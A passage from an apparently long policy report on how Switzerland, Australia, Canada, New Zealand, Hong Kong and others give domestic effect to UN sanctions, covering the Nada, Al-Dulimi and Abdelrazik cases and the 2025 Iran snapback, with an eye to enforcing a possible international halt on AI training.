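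An AI halt would need it too. The Embargo Act is broad enough to be useful, with an open-ended list of measures that includes restrictions on "scientific, technological and cultural exchange". But the measures have to implement "sanctions" that serve to secure compliance with international law. Punishing a country that broke a halt would easily fit that description. A general ban on training, aimed at companies that had broken no rule, might not, and the Federal Council might then have to use its constitutional power to protect the country's interests instead.

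### *Nada*: what a state can still decide

Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman, had lived since 1970 in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. The Al-Qaida committee listed him in November 2001 at the request of the United States. Two months later the Security Council ordered states to stop listed people from entering or crossing their territory. Nada kept a special border permit until October 2003, when the canton of Ticino revoked it after criticism from UN monitors. After that he could not leave the enclave, even to visit the rest of Italy, without breaking the ban.

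Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of him in May 2005 because they could not substantiate the accusations. He asked the government to take his name off the Swiss annex, but it replied that it could not do so while the UN still listed him. The Federal Court, Switzerland's highest, agreed in 2007. It conceded that he had no effective remedy, and it told the migration office to grant every exemption the UN rules allowed. The office had refused several of his requests. It granted him only two trips, of one and two days, which he considered too short for a man in his seventies.

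In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the Grand Chamber, the largest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, unanimously found that Switzerland had breached Nada's rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy. The court accepted that the resolution expressly required the travel ban. But it held, following the EU court in *Kadi*, that states may choose how to carry out a resolution. It found some flexibility in this one because the ban did not apply where entry was "necessary" for a judicial process, and another paragraph urged states to strengthen enforcement "where appropriate". The court concluded that Switzerland's latitude was "admittedly limited but nevertheless real", and that Switzerland should have tried everything possible to adapt the ban to the circumstances of an old man living in an enclave.

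Switzerland's most notable failure was waiting until September 2009, more than four years after it closed its investigation, to tell the committee about the closure. The committee removed Nada from its list three weeks later.

Four judges voted for the result but did not accept that Switzerland had this latitude. They said "where appropriate" only let states choose between passing a law and taking an administrative measure. Three of the four, led by the court's president, Nicolas Bratza, said Switzerland had to apply the ban but also had to use every available exemption and do what it could to get the ban lifted. They based the breach on these additional duties.

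Their explanation is more convincing, and it fits a system in which listings take effect automatically. Officials cannot decide whether a listing applies, but they can limit its effect on the person. Under the 2025 ordinance, the migration office can admit a listed person for court proceedings or on other grounds the committee accepts, and SECO can release money to prevent hardship.

### *Al-Dulimi*: checking a listing for arbitrariness

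The second case concerned a large amount of money. According to the Security Council, Khalaf Al-Dulimi had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. His assets fell under resolution 1483 of May 2003, which caused Sweden legal difficulties. Switzerland was used to freezing assets, but transferring them to the Development Fund for Iraq was new. The Federal Council took almost a year to adopt a separate confiscation ordinance, which it based directly on the constitution.

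In November 2006 the economics department ordered the confiscation of about 270 million francs belonging to Al-Dulimi and a Panamanian company he managed, Montana Management. They appealed to the Federal Court, which checked only that their names were on the UN list and that the assets were theirs, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016).

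On 21 June 2016 the Grand Chamber held by fifteen votes to two that Switzerland had breached the applicants' right to a fair hearing (Human Rights Law Centre, *ECHR finding that UN sanctions in Switzerland incompatible with international human rights*, 2016). The majority presumed that the Security Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it makes that clear. The express travel ban in *Nada* had overcome this presumption. Resolution 1483 did not expressly forbid courts to examine a listing, so the majority saw no conflict between obeying it and holding a fair hearing. In the majority's view, the Swiss authorities should have made sure that the listings were not arbitrary before enforcing the sanctions.

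The dissenters objected that the resolution left no room for such a check. Its text supports them, because it required states to freeze the assets "without delay" and "immediately" transfer them, which is hard to do while a judge hears evidence. The only exception was for assets already subject to a lien or judgment, so the Council had considered courts and made room only for earlier rulings. On this view the two duties did conflict, and Article 103 of the Charter gave priority to the UN's. Judge Kūris, one of the fifteen in the majority, agreed that Switzerland had breached the right but did not fully support the reasoning, according to his separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights case.

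The majority probably stretched the resolution, but it asked for much less than the EU courts have since *Kadi*.

The timing of the check is a bigger problem for Switzerland, because its automatic rule, in force for three and a half months by the date of the judgment, leaves no time to examine a listing before a freeze. A narrow reading of the duty to check first seems more likely than a literal one, which would make automatic adoption unlawful. Al-Dulimi stood to lose his money permanently, so a later hearing would have been of little use to him, whereas a court can lift an ordinary freeze. LawInside, a Swiss legal digest, describes the judgment as giving a right of review to people whose assets are already frozen. The Federal Council evidently saw no obstacle, since it repeated the automatic rule in the 2025 ordinance.

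That ordinance contains no procedure for reviewing a listing. The Embargo Act provides for appeals against "rulings made under this Act", but when a UN listing applies automatically, no Swiss authority has made a ruling. A listed person would probably have to ask SECO to release the frozen money and then appeal against its refusal.

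## Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Hong Kong: similar statutes, different safeguards

Britain no longer relies on its 1946 Act, but Canada and New Zealand still have very similar laws. Both let the executive make whatever regulations appear "necessary or expedient" for carrying out UN sanctions, the same words the British Supreme Court found too general in *Ahmed*. Australia's Act is more detailed. Under Hong Kong's Ordinance, the executive acts on instructions from the Chinese government rather than directly on Security Council decisions.

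| | Trigger | Who makes the regulations | Can they override other statutes? | Can the legislature annul them? | Do UN list changes then apply automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A binding Chapter VII decision that does not involve armed force | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Yes, including later Acts unless they expressly provide otherwise | Yes, either house | Yes, within a regime already in Australian law |
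| Canada | An Article 41 measure that the Council calls on Canada to apply | Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet | Probably not | Only if both houses agree within 40 days | Generally yes |
| New Zealand | An Article 41 measure that the Council calls on New Zealand to apply | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Yes | Yes, its single house | Yes, where the regulations refer to UN designations |
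| Hong Kong | An instruction from China's foreign ministry | Chief Executive | Probably not | No | Apparently yes for the ISIL and Al-Qaida list |

### Regulations that prevail over statutes

A regulation normally ranks below an act of parliament, so an exporter might challenge a sanctions regulation by citing a statute that permits the sale. Section 2(2) of New Zealand's *United Nations Act 1946* rules out that challenge by providing that a regulation made under the Act is not invalid "because of any repugnancy to any Act".

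In the Australian Government's published text of Australia's sanctions statute, section 9 puts sanctions regulations above earlier federal Acts and above state law. Section 10 protects them from later Acts too, unless the later Act expressly provides that it applies despite the sanctions law. In Australia, the sponsors of the Byrd Amendment, which reopened the American trade in Rhodesian chrome, would have had to write the conflict with the sanctions law into their bill or persuade a court that a general "notwithstanding any other provision of law" was express enough. Section 10 protects sanctions with a presumption similar to the one *Ahmed* used to protect individuals from them.

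Canada's *United Nations Act* (1985) has no such clause, so an Act of Parliament would probably override a regulation that contradicted it. One witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "there's no discretion" in what the government implements under the Act, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. That may describe Canadian practice, but the words "necessary or expedient" allow some discretion, as British ministers showed when they added their own test of suspicion when implementing resolution 1373.

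The penalties differ more than the powers do. Breaking the regulations can lead to ten years in prison in Canada but at most twelve months in New Zealand, where the maximum fine for a company is $100,000. According to the explanatory note to New Zealand's *Autonomous Sanctions Bill*, these penalties had not been updated since 1990. If New Zealand used the Act to carry out an AI halt, a company partway through an expensive training run might treat the fine as a minor cost, although its managers would still risk prison.

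New Zealand's regulations can follow changes to the UN list without further action by the government. New Zealand Legislation's *United Nations Sanctions (Iran) Regulations 2025* (2025) put the restored Iran sanctions into effect, and regulation 4 covers people whom the Security Council or its committee designates later. The foreign minister may publish their names but does not have to. Under the 1946 Act, publishing a regulation counts as notice to everyone concerned, but the published regulation does not include names the UN adds later. New Zealand banks, like Swiss banks, therefore have to monitor the UN list themselves.

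### Australia: quick with names, slow with regimes

If the Al-Qaida committee listed Corvane Trading, the fictional shipping agent, its Sydney account would freeze as quickly as its Zurich account. Section 6(3) of the Australian Act lets regulations adopt a document "as in force or existing from time to time", which ministers use to tie freezes to the UN's current list. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, praised Australia in 2015 for freezing assets automatically once the UN designates somebody for terrorism. Under section 6(3), a regulation could also adopt a UN list of goods, or a limit on computing power, and follow it as it changed.

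The Australian Sanctions Office's 2026 notice *Listings under Parts 3 and 4* shows two of the ways UN sanctions take effect in Australia. The existing Sudan regulations already applied to four people named by the UN's Sudan committee, so the office only had to add them to its public list. The notice also covered three people and the Balochistan Liberation Army, whom the foreign minister had listed under resolution 1373. That resolution has no UN list, so these listings needed an Australian legal instrument.

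In Australia, trade bans need local regulations, but asset freezes need them only when the UN regime is new. When the UN adds a name to a regime Australia has already adopted, the freeze applies without new regulations. The *Charter of the United Nations (Dealing with Assets) Regulations 2008* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2008) set common rules on frozen assets, such as which payments a minister may permit and how banks report to the police. They apply to a fixed list of UN regimes, which ministers have to amend when the Security Council creates a new one.

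Australia took 1,142 days to put the UN arms embargo and asset freeze on Haitian gang leaders and their supporters into effect. The Council imposed both measures, along with a travel ban, on 21 October 2022. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Charter of the United Nations (Sanctions—Haiti) Regulations 2025* (2025) brought Australia's arms ban and asset freeze into force on 6 December 2025. Sweden's regulator had frozen the assets of the gang leader Luckson Elan three days after the UN listed him in September 2024. Unless another Australian law applied, a bank in Sydney could legally have paid out any money it held for him for another fourteen months.

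The Haiti regulations are a few pages long, but they had to specify many details that a UN list does not. They define arms to include body armour, handcuffs and whips. They exempt aid workers, and apply to Australians abroad and anyone using an Australian ship. A listed person who needs money for food or rent must get a permit from the minister, who has to notify the UN committee and give it five working days to object. The committee must approve payments for unusual expenses.

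Even then, the regulations were not enough by themselves. The Australian Act lets regulations impose no more than a modest fine. For a breach to count as an offence under the Act, punishable by up to ten years in prison, the minister must name each prohibition in a separate declaration. A third instrument added Haiti to the 2008 list of regimes. These steps are not difficult, but a government that wanted to enforce an AI halt on the day of the vote would need all three instruments ready.

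The Haiti regulations cover names designated under the 2022 resolution or "an equivalent paragraph of a later resolution", so a routine renewal by the Council should not require new regulations.

The government held no public consultation on the companion instrument. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) defends it on human rights grounds, noting that listed people can obtain permits for basic expenses and seek judicial review. It also acknowledges that a parliamentary human rights committee has doubted whether Australia's sanctions laws are proportionate. Judicial review is a limited safeguard here because, although a court could review the refusal of a permit, no Australian official has made a listing decision for it to review when a name comes from the UN committee. Hany Youssef faced the same problem in Britain.

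### When the UN lifts a measure

Under section 8 of the Act, Australian regulations, unlike British ones, cease to have effect as soon as Article 25 of the UN Charter no longer requires Australia to carry out the Security Council decision they implement. They "do not revive" if the obligation returns, so if the Council lifts a measure and later restores it, Australia must make new regulations.

Automatic expiry protects traders from an embargo that has ended, but the expired regulations can remain in published law and mislead readers. Australia's Mali regulations expired with the UN sanctions on 31 August 2023, but the government did not remove the text until March 2026, in a large update described in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2026). A lawyer reading the regulations in 2025 would have needed to know that the UN sanctions had ended to realise that the regulations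 no longer applied.

The same update put several earlier UN decisions into Australian law. It added a port-call ban to the Libya sanctions, dropped notification rules for the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the Council had ended in 2022, and adjusted the Iraq arms embargo to reflect, among other things, a 2004 resolution. Most delays do little harm when the UN has relaxed a measure, because under section 8 the stricter Australian rule has probably lapsed already. A delay in adding a prohibition is more serious because the prohibition binds nobody until it is added.

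Canada's Act has no expiry clause. In 2026 the government amended its regulations on four African countries, mainly to carry out Council resolutions from 2025, according to RRI Canada's *Updating UN Sanctions Rules for Four Conflict-Affected States* (2026). One amendment removed the arms embargo on the government of the Central African Republic, a change that the Australian statement traces to a 2024 resolution. Canadian firms therefore seem to have remained banned from supplying arms to that government well after the UN had lifted its embargo.

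### A Canadian stranded in Khartoum

Canada's Al-Qaida regulations applied to anyone on the UN committee's list, including Canadians. Abousfian Abdelrazik had come to Canada from Sudan as a refugee and become a citizen. In 2003 he went back to visit his sick mother. Sudan detained him twice, and he says his jailers tortured him. The committee listed him in July 2006, shortly after his second release.

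His passport had expired by then. He could not earn or receive money freely, because the freeze made it a crime for Canadians to give him any without permission. Canada's federal police reported in 2007 that they had no current substantive information linking him to crime. The Canadian government supported his removal from the list, but the committee refused. From April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum.

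Officials had told him he would get an emergency passport if he had a paid ticket home. Supporters in Canada bought him a ticket, risking prosecution. On 3 April 2009, the day of the flight, the foreign minister refused the passport on national security grounds.

In *Abdelrazik v. Canada* (June 2009), Justice Russel Zinn of the Federal Court held that the government had breached Abdelrazik's right to enter Canada, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees to every citizen. Zinn also found, on the balance of probabilities, that Canada's intelligence service had been complicit in Abdelrazik's first detention.

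The government's main defence was the UN travel ban. The resolution required states to stop listed people from entering or crossing their territory, but it did not oblige any state to turn away its own nationals. Government lawyers argued that this exception allowed Abdelrazik to enter Canada but not to pass through the countries on the way. Zinn replied that on this reading the exception would help only a citizen who was already at the border. He also held that flying over a country did not count as passing through its territory under the resolution.

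His reading is persuasive because it gives the exception some practical use. It would also have helped Youssef Nada, the Italian citizen confined to an Italian enclave inside Switzerland. If the exception for nationals includes the journey home, Switzerland had no duty to stop him from crossing its territory to reach the rest of Italy. The European Court of Human Rights decided Nada's case on other grounds three years later.

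Zinn called the UN's listing procedure "a denial of basic legal remedies", but he did not strike down the Canadian regulations. He enforced Abdelrazik's right to return to Canada, which the resolution left room for, by ordering the government to give him an emergency passport and get him home. The government also had to have him appear in court so that the judge could see it had complied. Abdelrazik landed in Canada on 27 June 2009. The court did not lift the sanctions, and his assets stayed frozen until the UN removed him from its list in November 2011.

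Canada's Parliament would also have found it hard to intervene. Ministers must present each regulation to Parliament promptly, but the Senate and the House of Commons must both resolve to annul it within 40 days, not counting long breaks, for it to lapse. In Britain and Australia one house is enough. Australia's houses can get that chance late too. Ministers tabled the Haiti regulations on 19 January 2026, 44 days after they took effect, according to the Federal Register of Legislation.

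### Hong Kong: an instruction from Beijing

Hong Kong's legislature has no power to annul the regulations that put UN sanctions into effect. Before 1997, Britain extended UN sanctions to the colony by Orders in Council. The United Nations Sanctions Ordinance, passed in the month of the handover to China, gave Britain's role to Beijing. Under section 3, the Chief Executive, who heads Hong Kong's government, must make regulations when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs tells Hong Kong to implement UN sanctions.

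The Chief Executive therefore has less choice than ministers in the other three places, who may decline to act. But the duty begins only when the ministry gives an instruction, so a Security Council decision can bind China for months while Hong Kong's government has no power under the Ordinance to carry it out. Hong Kong also needs an instruction to end sanctions. In November 2010 the ministry told it to lift those on Sierra Leone, and Hong Kong then made two repeal regulations, according to a government paper to the Hong Kong Legislative Council.

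Hong Kong's own government, as well as Beijing, could cause delay. The Chief Executive received an instruction about sanctions on North Korea in May 2012 but did not order the regulation until 25 September, after consulting the cabinet. It took effect three days later, four months after the instruction, according to papers published by the Hong Kong Legislative Council.

Expiry dates caused a different problem. Hong Kong's regulation on Côte d'Ivoire expired at midnight on 30 April 2012, according to another Hong Kong Legislative Council paper. The Security Council had renewed the sanctions a few days earlier, but what appears to be the replacement regulation came into force only on 28 September. For almost five months, Hong Kong had no regulation under the Ordinance to carry out sanctions that still bound China.

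Hong Kong sometimes acts quickly. It amended its Haiti regulation on 9 May 2025, according to the Registry for Trust and Company Service Providers' *Gazettal and Commencement of UN Sanctions Regulations* (2025), seven months before Australia had any Haiti regulations. Changes to the names on a sanctions list can be much faster. On 6 November 2025 the Security Council removed Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and his interior minister from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. The Law Society of Hong Kong (2025) posted the news for solicitors the next day. That would be very quick if each change needed its own instruction and regulation, so the existing regulation probably adopts changes to the UN list automatically.

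The Ordinance is poorly suited to an AI halt because its definition of a sanction refers to measures against "a place outside the People's Republic of China". Hong Kong could use the Ordinance to stop exports of processors to a country that broke the halt, but a ban on training AI inside Hong Kong would need another legal basis.

Section 3(5) excludes the legislature by exempting these regulations from two general rules, as a legal service report to the Hong Kong Legislative Council notes. One would have let members amend a regulation after it was made, and the other governs regulations that need their approval. Legislators have objected since the 2000s, when they set up a subcommittee to examine how Hong Kong implements UN sanctions. Members argued that the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, gives law-making power to the legislature, and that the Ordinance handed too much of it to the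 Chief Executive. The government answered that sanctions are foreign affairs, which the Basic Law reserves to Beijing, and that the legislature had itself passed the Ordinance. The subcommittee could question officials about a regulation already in force but could not amend it.

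## The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025: one decision, seven timetables

UN sanctions on Iran came back into force on 28 September 2025, just over ten years after the Security Council agreed to lift them. Governments had known the text of these sanctions since 2010 and had a month's warning that they might return. The EU began freezing assets a day later, but Australia took 75 days. Even laws that already followed the UN list automatically, as in Britain and Switzerland, did not cover the returning names until they were amended.

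### How snapback works

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which relaxed the earlier UN sanctions and set dates for the remaining restrictions to expire. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran gradually stopped complying with it, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Regulations Implementing the United Nations Resolutions on Iran* (2025).

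Russia or China could have vetoed any ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators designed a procedure that a veto could not block. If a party to the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one of them could bring the sanctions back even if every other state on the Council disagreed.

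France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. They accused Iran of stockpiling too much uranium, enriching it in ways the deal prohibited and obstructing inspectors, according to the Australian Sanctions Office's *Exports Goods Prohibited to Iran Under Snapback* (2025). Talks at the UN on extending the deal failed, and the sanctions returned when the 30 days ran out.

The restored sanctions come from resolutions 1737, 1747, 1803 and 1929, which the Council adopted between 2006 and 2010. They ban trade with Iran in arms and in goods that could help it build nuclear weapons or missiles, and they freeze the assets of people and organisations on a UN list. Governments therefore had to restore both the bans and the list at the same time.

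### Seven dates

| | What took effect | Date | Days after 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Asset freezes, then trade measures | 29 and 30 September 2025 | 1 and 2 |
| Canada | Asset freezes and trade measures | 30 September 2025 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | Asset freezes and trade measures | 1 October 2025 | 3 |
| New Zealand | Asset freezes and most trade measures | 18 October 2025 | 20 |
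| Switzerland, names | Asset freezes | 21 October 2025 | 23 |
| Switzerland, other measures | Trade and financial measures | 12 December 2025 | 75 |
| Australia | Asset freezes and trade measures | 12 December 2025 | 75 |

The EU used three main regulations, according to Baker McKenzie. One covered names on the UN's sanctions list, another covered people and companies the EU had sanctioned on its own before the deal, and the third covered trade. The Swiss Federal Council's *Total revision of the Ordinance on Measures against the Islamic Republic* (2025) describes the EU as reactivating suspended sanctions. This helps explain the speed, since EU ministers were mostly bringing back rules that earlier ministers had negotiated. They also went well beyond what the UN required, for example by freezing the assets of Iran's central bank and banning imports of Iranian crude oil.

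Even so, the EU seems at first to have left 46 people and organisations out of its regulation of 29 September. Sweden's regulator froze their assets in October using an interim power, which covers only names the EU has not yet listed. In member states without an interim freeze, banks may have had no duty to freeze these people's and organisations' money.

Canada's cabinet made its regulations on 30 September, and they took effect that day, before they appeared in the official gazette. Officials wrote that names the UN lists enter Canadian law "automatically via reference". But the regulations also replaced the definition of a "designated person" with one based on resolution 1737 and deleted the references to resolution 2231, so the automatic listing seems to have depended on a cabinet decision first.

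Canada could act quickly partly because the sanctions changed little there. It trades less than $300 million a year with Iran, over 90 per cent of it in agricultural goods, and its own sanctions and export controls already covered most of what the UN was banning. Officials found only two activities that no other Canadian rules covered: transporting certain nuclear and missile goods from Iran, and servicing Iranian ships carrying prohibited cargo. They knew of no Canadian company that did either, though they lacked the data to be sure about the ships. An AI halt would interrupt large businesses on its first day, so the two days Canada took to apply these sanctions are weak evidence of how fast it could carry out a halt.

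### Britain's automatic clause

The UK Government's instrument was the *Iran (Sanctions) (Nuclear) (EU Exit) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), S.I. 2025/1052. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, signed it on Monday 29 September, the first working day after the sanctions returned. He laid it before Parliament on 30 September, and it took effect on 1 October.

It amended Iran regulations from 2019, which already contained the kind of clause that section 13 of the 2018 Act requires, making anyone the UN names a designated person in Britain. But that clause covered only names listed under resolution 2231, specifically paragraph 6(c) of its Annex B. Snapback restored names listed under paragraph 12 of resolution 1737. The clause did not cover those names on 28 September, so the UN listing alone did not freeze any assets in Britain.

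Doughty's amendment replaced the old reference with one to paragraph 12 of resolution 1737, read together with paragraphs of the three later resolutions. The clause worked automatically again from 1 October, so Britain will follow further changes to the list without new regulations. The ISIL and Al-Qaida regulations are less likely to fail this way because they refer to a list rather than a paragraph.

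Other changes dealt with people and companies that the UN had listed, removed and then listed again. The 2019 regulations made an exception for debts that arose "before the date on which the person became" designated. A company listed in 2007 and again in 2025 has two such dates, so it was unclear whether a debt from 2018 qualified. The new wording covers a debt from any date when the person was not designated. The Treasury can also license payments under contracts from the years when a person was off the list, if the work is consistent with the nuclear deal and the restored resolutions.

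The amendment also lets the Treasury pay what it owes on any British government bond held by a listed Iranian bank, provided the money goes into a frozen account or one of a few other specified accounts. Without this exception, Britain might have had to break its own sanctions or default on the bond.

The UK Parliament did not have to vote on the sanctions, and banks had been applying them for almost two weeks before a parliamentary committee first considered them. According to the UK Parliament's *Iran (Sanctions) (Nuclear) (EU Exit) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a Lords committee considered the instrument on 14 October and a joint committee on 22 October, and the procedure ended in both Houses on 21 November.

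### The 121 names

The UK Government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) names 121 people and organisations. Britain had already listed 78 of them under its own powers, according to Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025), so officials only had to note on those entries that UN sanctions now also applied. The three-day delay therefore mattered mainly for the other 43.

Autonomous sanctions were also quicker. On 29 September, two days before the UN names took effect, Britain used its own powers to list another 71 people and organisations linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury gave customers of several Iranian banks and companies until 28 October or 12 November to wind down their dealings. It also warned that licences it had issued under the old UN sanctions had lapsed when the UN removed the names, so anyone who still needed one had to reapply.

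Snapback revived the list as it had stood before the deal, and nobody reviewed the names first, so the list was badly out of date. It includes Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States killed in a drone strike in January 2020, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a nuclear scientist who was assassinated that November.

### Why Switzerland's automatic rule missed the names

Switzerland's economics department added 24 people and 23 organisations by amending an annex to the Iran ordinance on 20 October, and the freeze began at 11 pm the next day, according to the Swiss government. The department added the names itself, although Switzerland has adopted changes to UN lists automatically since 2016 and so should have been the first country to freeze the returning names.

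The Swiss announcements do not explain why the automatic rule failed. Baker McKenzie told clients in 2016 that the rule applied to existing ordinances based on UN sanctions as well as new ones, so the Iran ordinance was not exempt. Switzerland also already had a prohibition to apply. Baker McKenzie's later note on the December revision describes the core of the ordinance's asset freeze as largely unchanged, with new names added to its annexes in October.

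The most likely explanation is that the ordinance no longer followed the right list. In 2017 the Swiss government matched annex 5 of the ordinance to the UN list, citing the automatic rule. Switzerland had rewritten the ordinance in January 2016 to fit resolution 2231, and remaining UN measures expired in October 2023, so annex 5 may no longer have had a current UN list to follow. Snapback then revived the older list under resolution 1737, and the names of October 2025 went into annex 6 instead. If this is right, the Swiss rule failed for much the same reason as the British clause, because it could follow changes to a list that Swiss law already used but could not switch to another one.

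The numbers fit this explanation. Britain had 43 names to add, Sweden's regulator froze 46 and Switzerland added 47. Many were probably the same people and organisations, removed from European lists during the deal and not relisted under autonomous sanctions.

The automatic rule did not cover the trade measures, which needed a decision by the Federal Council. The Federal Council adopted them on 12 December, and they took effect at 11 pm that night, 75 days after the UN's measures became binding on 28 September. Switzerland had taken 77 days over North Korea in 2016. This time the Federal Council was also deciding whether to copy EU measures that the UN did not require, on matters such as oil, metals and money transfers. It dealt with both sets of measures in one ordinance, which probably delayed the ones the UN required.

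### New Zealand and Australia: regulations that ran out

In a Cabinet paper, New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, described the new regulations as routine and based on a 2010 set that had implemented the same four resolutions. Cabinet approved the regulations on 13 October, and the Governor-General signed them the same day. Ministers also waived the usual rule that regulations take effect at least 28 days after publication.

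Peters chose 18 October as the starting date because the regulations that carried out the nuclear deal were due to expire that day. He wrote that matching the dates would avoid "any gap in our regulatory framework". But New Zealand had been required to enforce the restored sanctions since 28 September, 20 days earlier. The old regulations, which he called outdated in his paper, did not fill that gap because they implemented resolution 2231.

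New Zealand's registration rule took much longer to start than its other sanctions on Iran. Anyone in the country who wants to do business with Iran must first register with the foreign ministry and confirm that the business will not help Iran break the resolutions. The rule began on 1 February 2026, 126 days after the sanctions returned, because officials needed time to contact businesses and to rebuild and test the register. Customs officers' power to detain goods from unregistered traders began the same day, according to the regulations published by New Zealand Legislation.

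The return of the sanctions left Australia with fewer UN-based rules than before. Snapback replaced the restrictions in resolution 2231, so Australia's 2016 regulations on Iran expired with them on 28 September, a date set in the Australian Government's *Charter of the United Nations (Sanctions—Iran) Regulations 2025*. Under section 8 of the Australian Act, expired regulations do not revive, so those from before the deal could not take their place.

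Nothing replaced them until the Governor-General made new regulations on 11 December, effective the next day. Australia's autonomous sanctions filled part of the gap. The Australian Government's *Iran Sanctions Framework* divides the current restrictions into nine kinds. Five of these, including asset freezes and some export bans, also exist under the autonomous sanctions. The other four exist only under the UN sanctions and cover imports from Iran, Iranian investment in uranium mining and similar activities, missile technology, and business with certain Iranian companies. Exporters of military and nuclear goods also faced Australia's ordinary export controls. But an Australian firm that bought restricted goods from Iran in November 2025 would probably not have broken any sanctions law.

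The published law was misleading in the meantime. The register entry for the Australian Government's *Charter of the United Nations (Sanctions—Iran) Regulation 2016* (2016) runs to 25 March 2026, almost six months after the regulation stopped having effect. Only then did the Australian Government's *Charter of the United Nations Legislation Amendment (Sanctions) Regulations 2026* (2026) repeal the text and adjust the customs rules on Iran.

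Australia's new regulations are better drafted than Britain's in one respect. They freeze the assets of anyone listed under paragraph 12 of resolution 1737, and of anyone else the Security Council or its committee "decides is subject to the asset freeze measures relating to Iran". If the Council moves the freeze to a new resolution, the second phrase should still cover those listed, although section 8 could end the regulations if the original obligation lapsed. Britain would probably have to amend its clause again.

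### Which goods are banned

The restored resolutions ban trade in goods that appear on long technical lists. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes and occasionally revises the two main nuclear lists. The missile list comes from a group of exporting countries, and the UN has circulated several versions of it. Each government had to choose a version, and not all chose the same one.

Canada and Australia follow the nuclear lists as the agency amends them. New Zealand uses fixed editions, revisions 9 and 7, although the agency had reached revisions 14 and 12 by September 2025. Britain starts from revisions 11 and 8 and adopts later changes only if the Security Council or its committee makes them. For missiles, New Zealand uses a list from 2010, Britain one from 2012 and Canada one from 2015. Australia starts from the 2010 list but accepts any UN replacement.

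A component that the agency added to its nuclear lists in recent years may therefore be illegal to ship to Iran from Vancouver but not from Auckland, unless New Zealand's export controls or a separate decision under its regulations cover it. Automatic updating avoids this problem, but a change by a technical body abroad can then make a company's product illegal to ship there. New Zealand's exporters have more certainty but work from an older list.

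### Did the sanctions return at all?

Russia and China maintain that there was nothing to implement. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a US draft resolution to renew the panel of experts, which independently monitors the sanctions and reports violations to the Security Council. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

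Snapback had revived the panel's mandate, but the panel never started work. Members had to choose its experts by consensus, and after a year they had not appointed any. The veto ended the panel nine days before its mandate was due to expire.

Russia bases its argument on the scheduled end date of Resolution 2231, 18 October 2025. It told the Council that the resolution had expired that day, and that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue and no longer had it on its agenda. On this view, the September meeting had no legal basis. China agreed, arguing that the Council would lose credibility if members ignored expiry dates they had accepted. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports these statements and the replies.

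France replied that on 27 September 2025 snapback had restored resolution 1929, under which the panel operates. France was probably using the date in New York, where it was still the evening of the 27th. It added that the UN Secretary-General had acknowledged the restoration and that the Council was therefore legally required to renew the panel. Britain and the United States also treat the restored resolutions as binding on every UN member.

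The expiry date of resolution 2231 does not settle the dispute, because if snapback worked, the old resolutions came back into force three weeks before that date and no longer depended on 2231. Russia and China therefore need to show that the notice of August 2025 had no effect. They argued at the time that the three European governments could not use snapback against Iran because those governments had broken the deal and had not followed its procedure for disputes.

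This argument about the deal is serious, but it fits the resolution less well. Resolution 2231 let a party start the 30 days by notifying the Council of what it believed was a significant breach. The Council did not have to confirm the breach or examine the party's own record. The Canada Gazette describes the mechanism as a way to ensure swift consequences for Iran "even if some Council members disagreed". It could not serve that purpose if those members could cancel the notice by disputing it. The Western reading seems stronger, but Russia and China can act on their own reading at home.

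### What national law does with a disputed decision

In countries that accept snapback, the dispute makes little difference to banks. When Doughty signed the British regulations, he decided on the government's behalf that the UN obligation existed. A bank must obey those regulations, and it cannot justify a payment to a listed company by citing the Russian ambassador's position.

A listed company could still raise the question in court. In Britain it could argue that ministers could not make regulations to comply with a UN obligation that did not exist. A judge would probably be reluctant to contradict the government on whether a Security Council resolution was in force. If the company won, ministers could list it under their autonomous powers instead, provided it met the British criteria.

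Australia's regulations are, in theory, more open to legal challenge. The Act allows them only for decisions that the UN Charter requires Australia to carry out, so a court that accepted Russia's view would have to find that the regulations had no legal basis. Australia would then have only its autonomous sanctions and export controls, as it did during the 75-day gap.

Hong Kong will probably not reimpose the sanctions. Its government makes UN sanctions regulations when China's foreign ministry instructs it to, and the ministry is unlikely to order sanctions that China considers expired. A bank with branches in London and Hong Kong could therefore have to freeze an Iranian customer's money in London while no UN sanctions regulation required it to do so in Hong Kong.

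Russia and China can also make the sanctions less flexible in countries that do apply them, because many exceptions depend on the sanctions committee, which decides by consensus. In Australia, permits for food or rent still work if the committee does nothing, but a permit for an unusual expense needs the committee's approval, and a member that denies the sanctions exist can block that approval indefinitely.

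After the veto, the United States said it would concentrate on appointing a chair for the committee and updating the names on its list. It will need Russia and China to agree to that too, so Soleimani and Fakhrizadeh may stay on the list for some time.

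## How reliably states carry out UN listings

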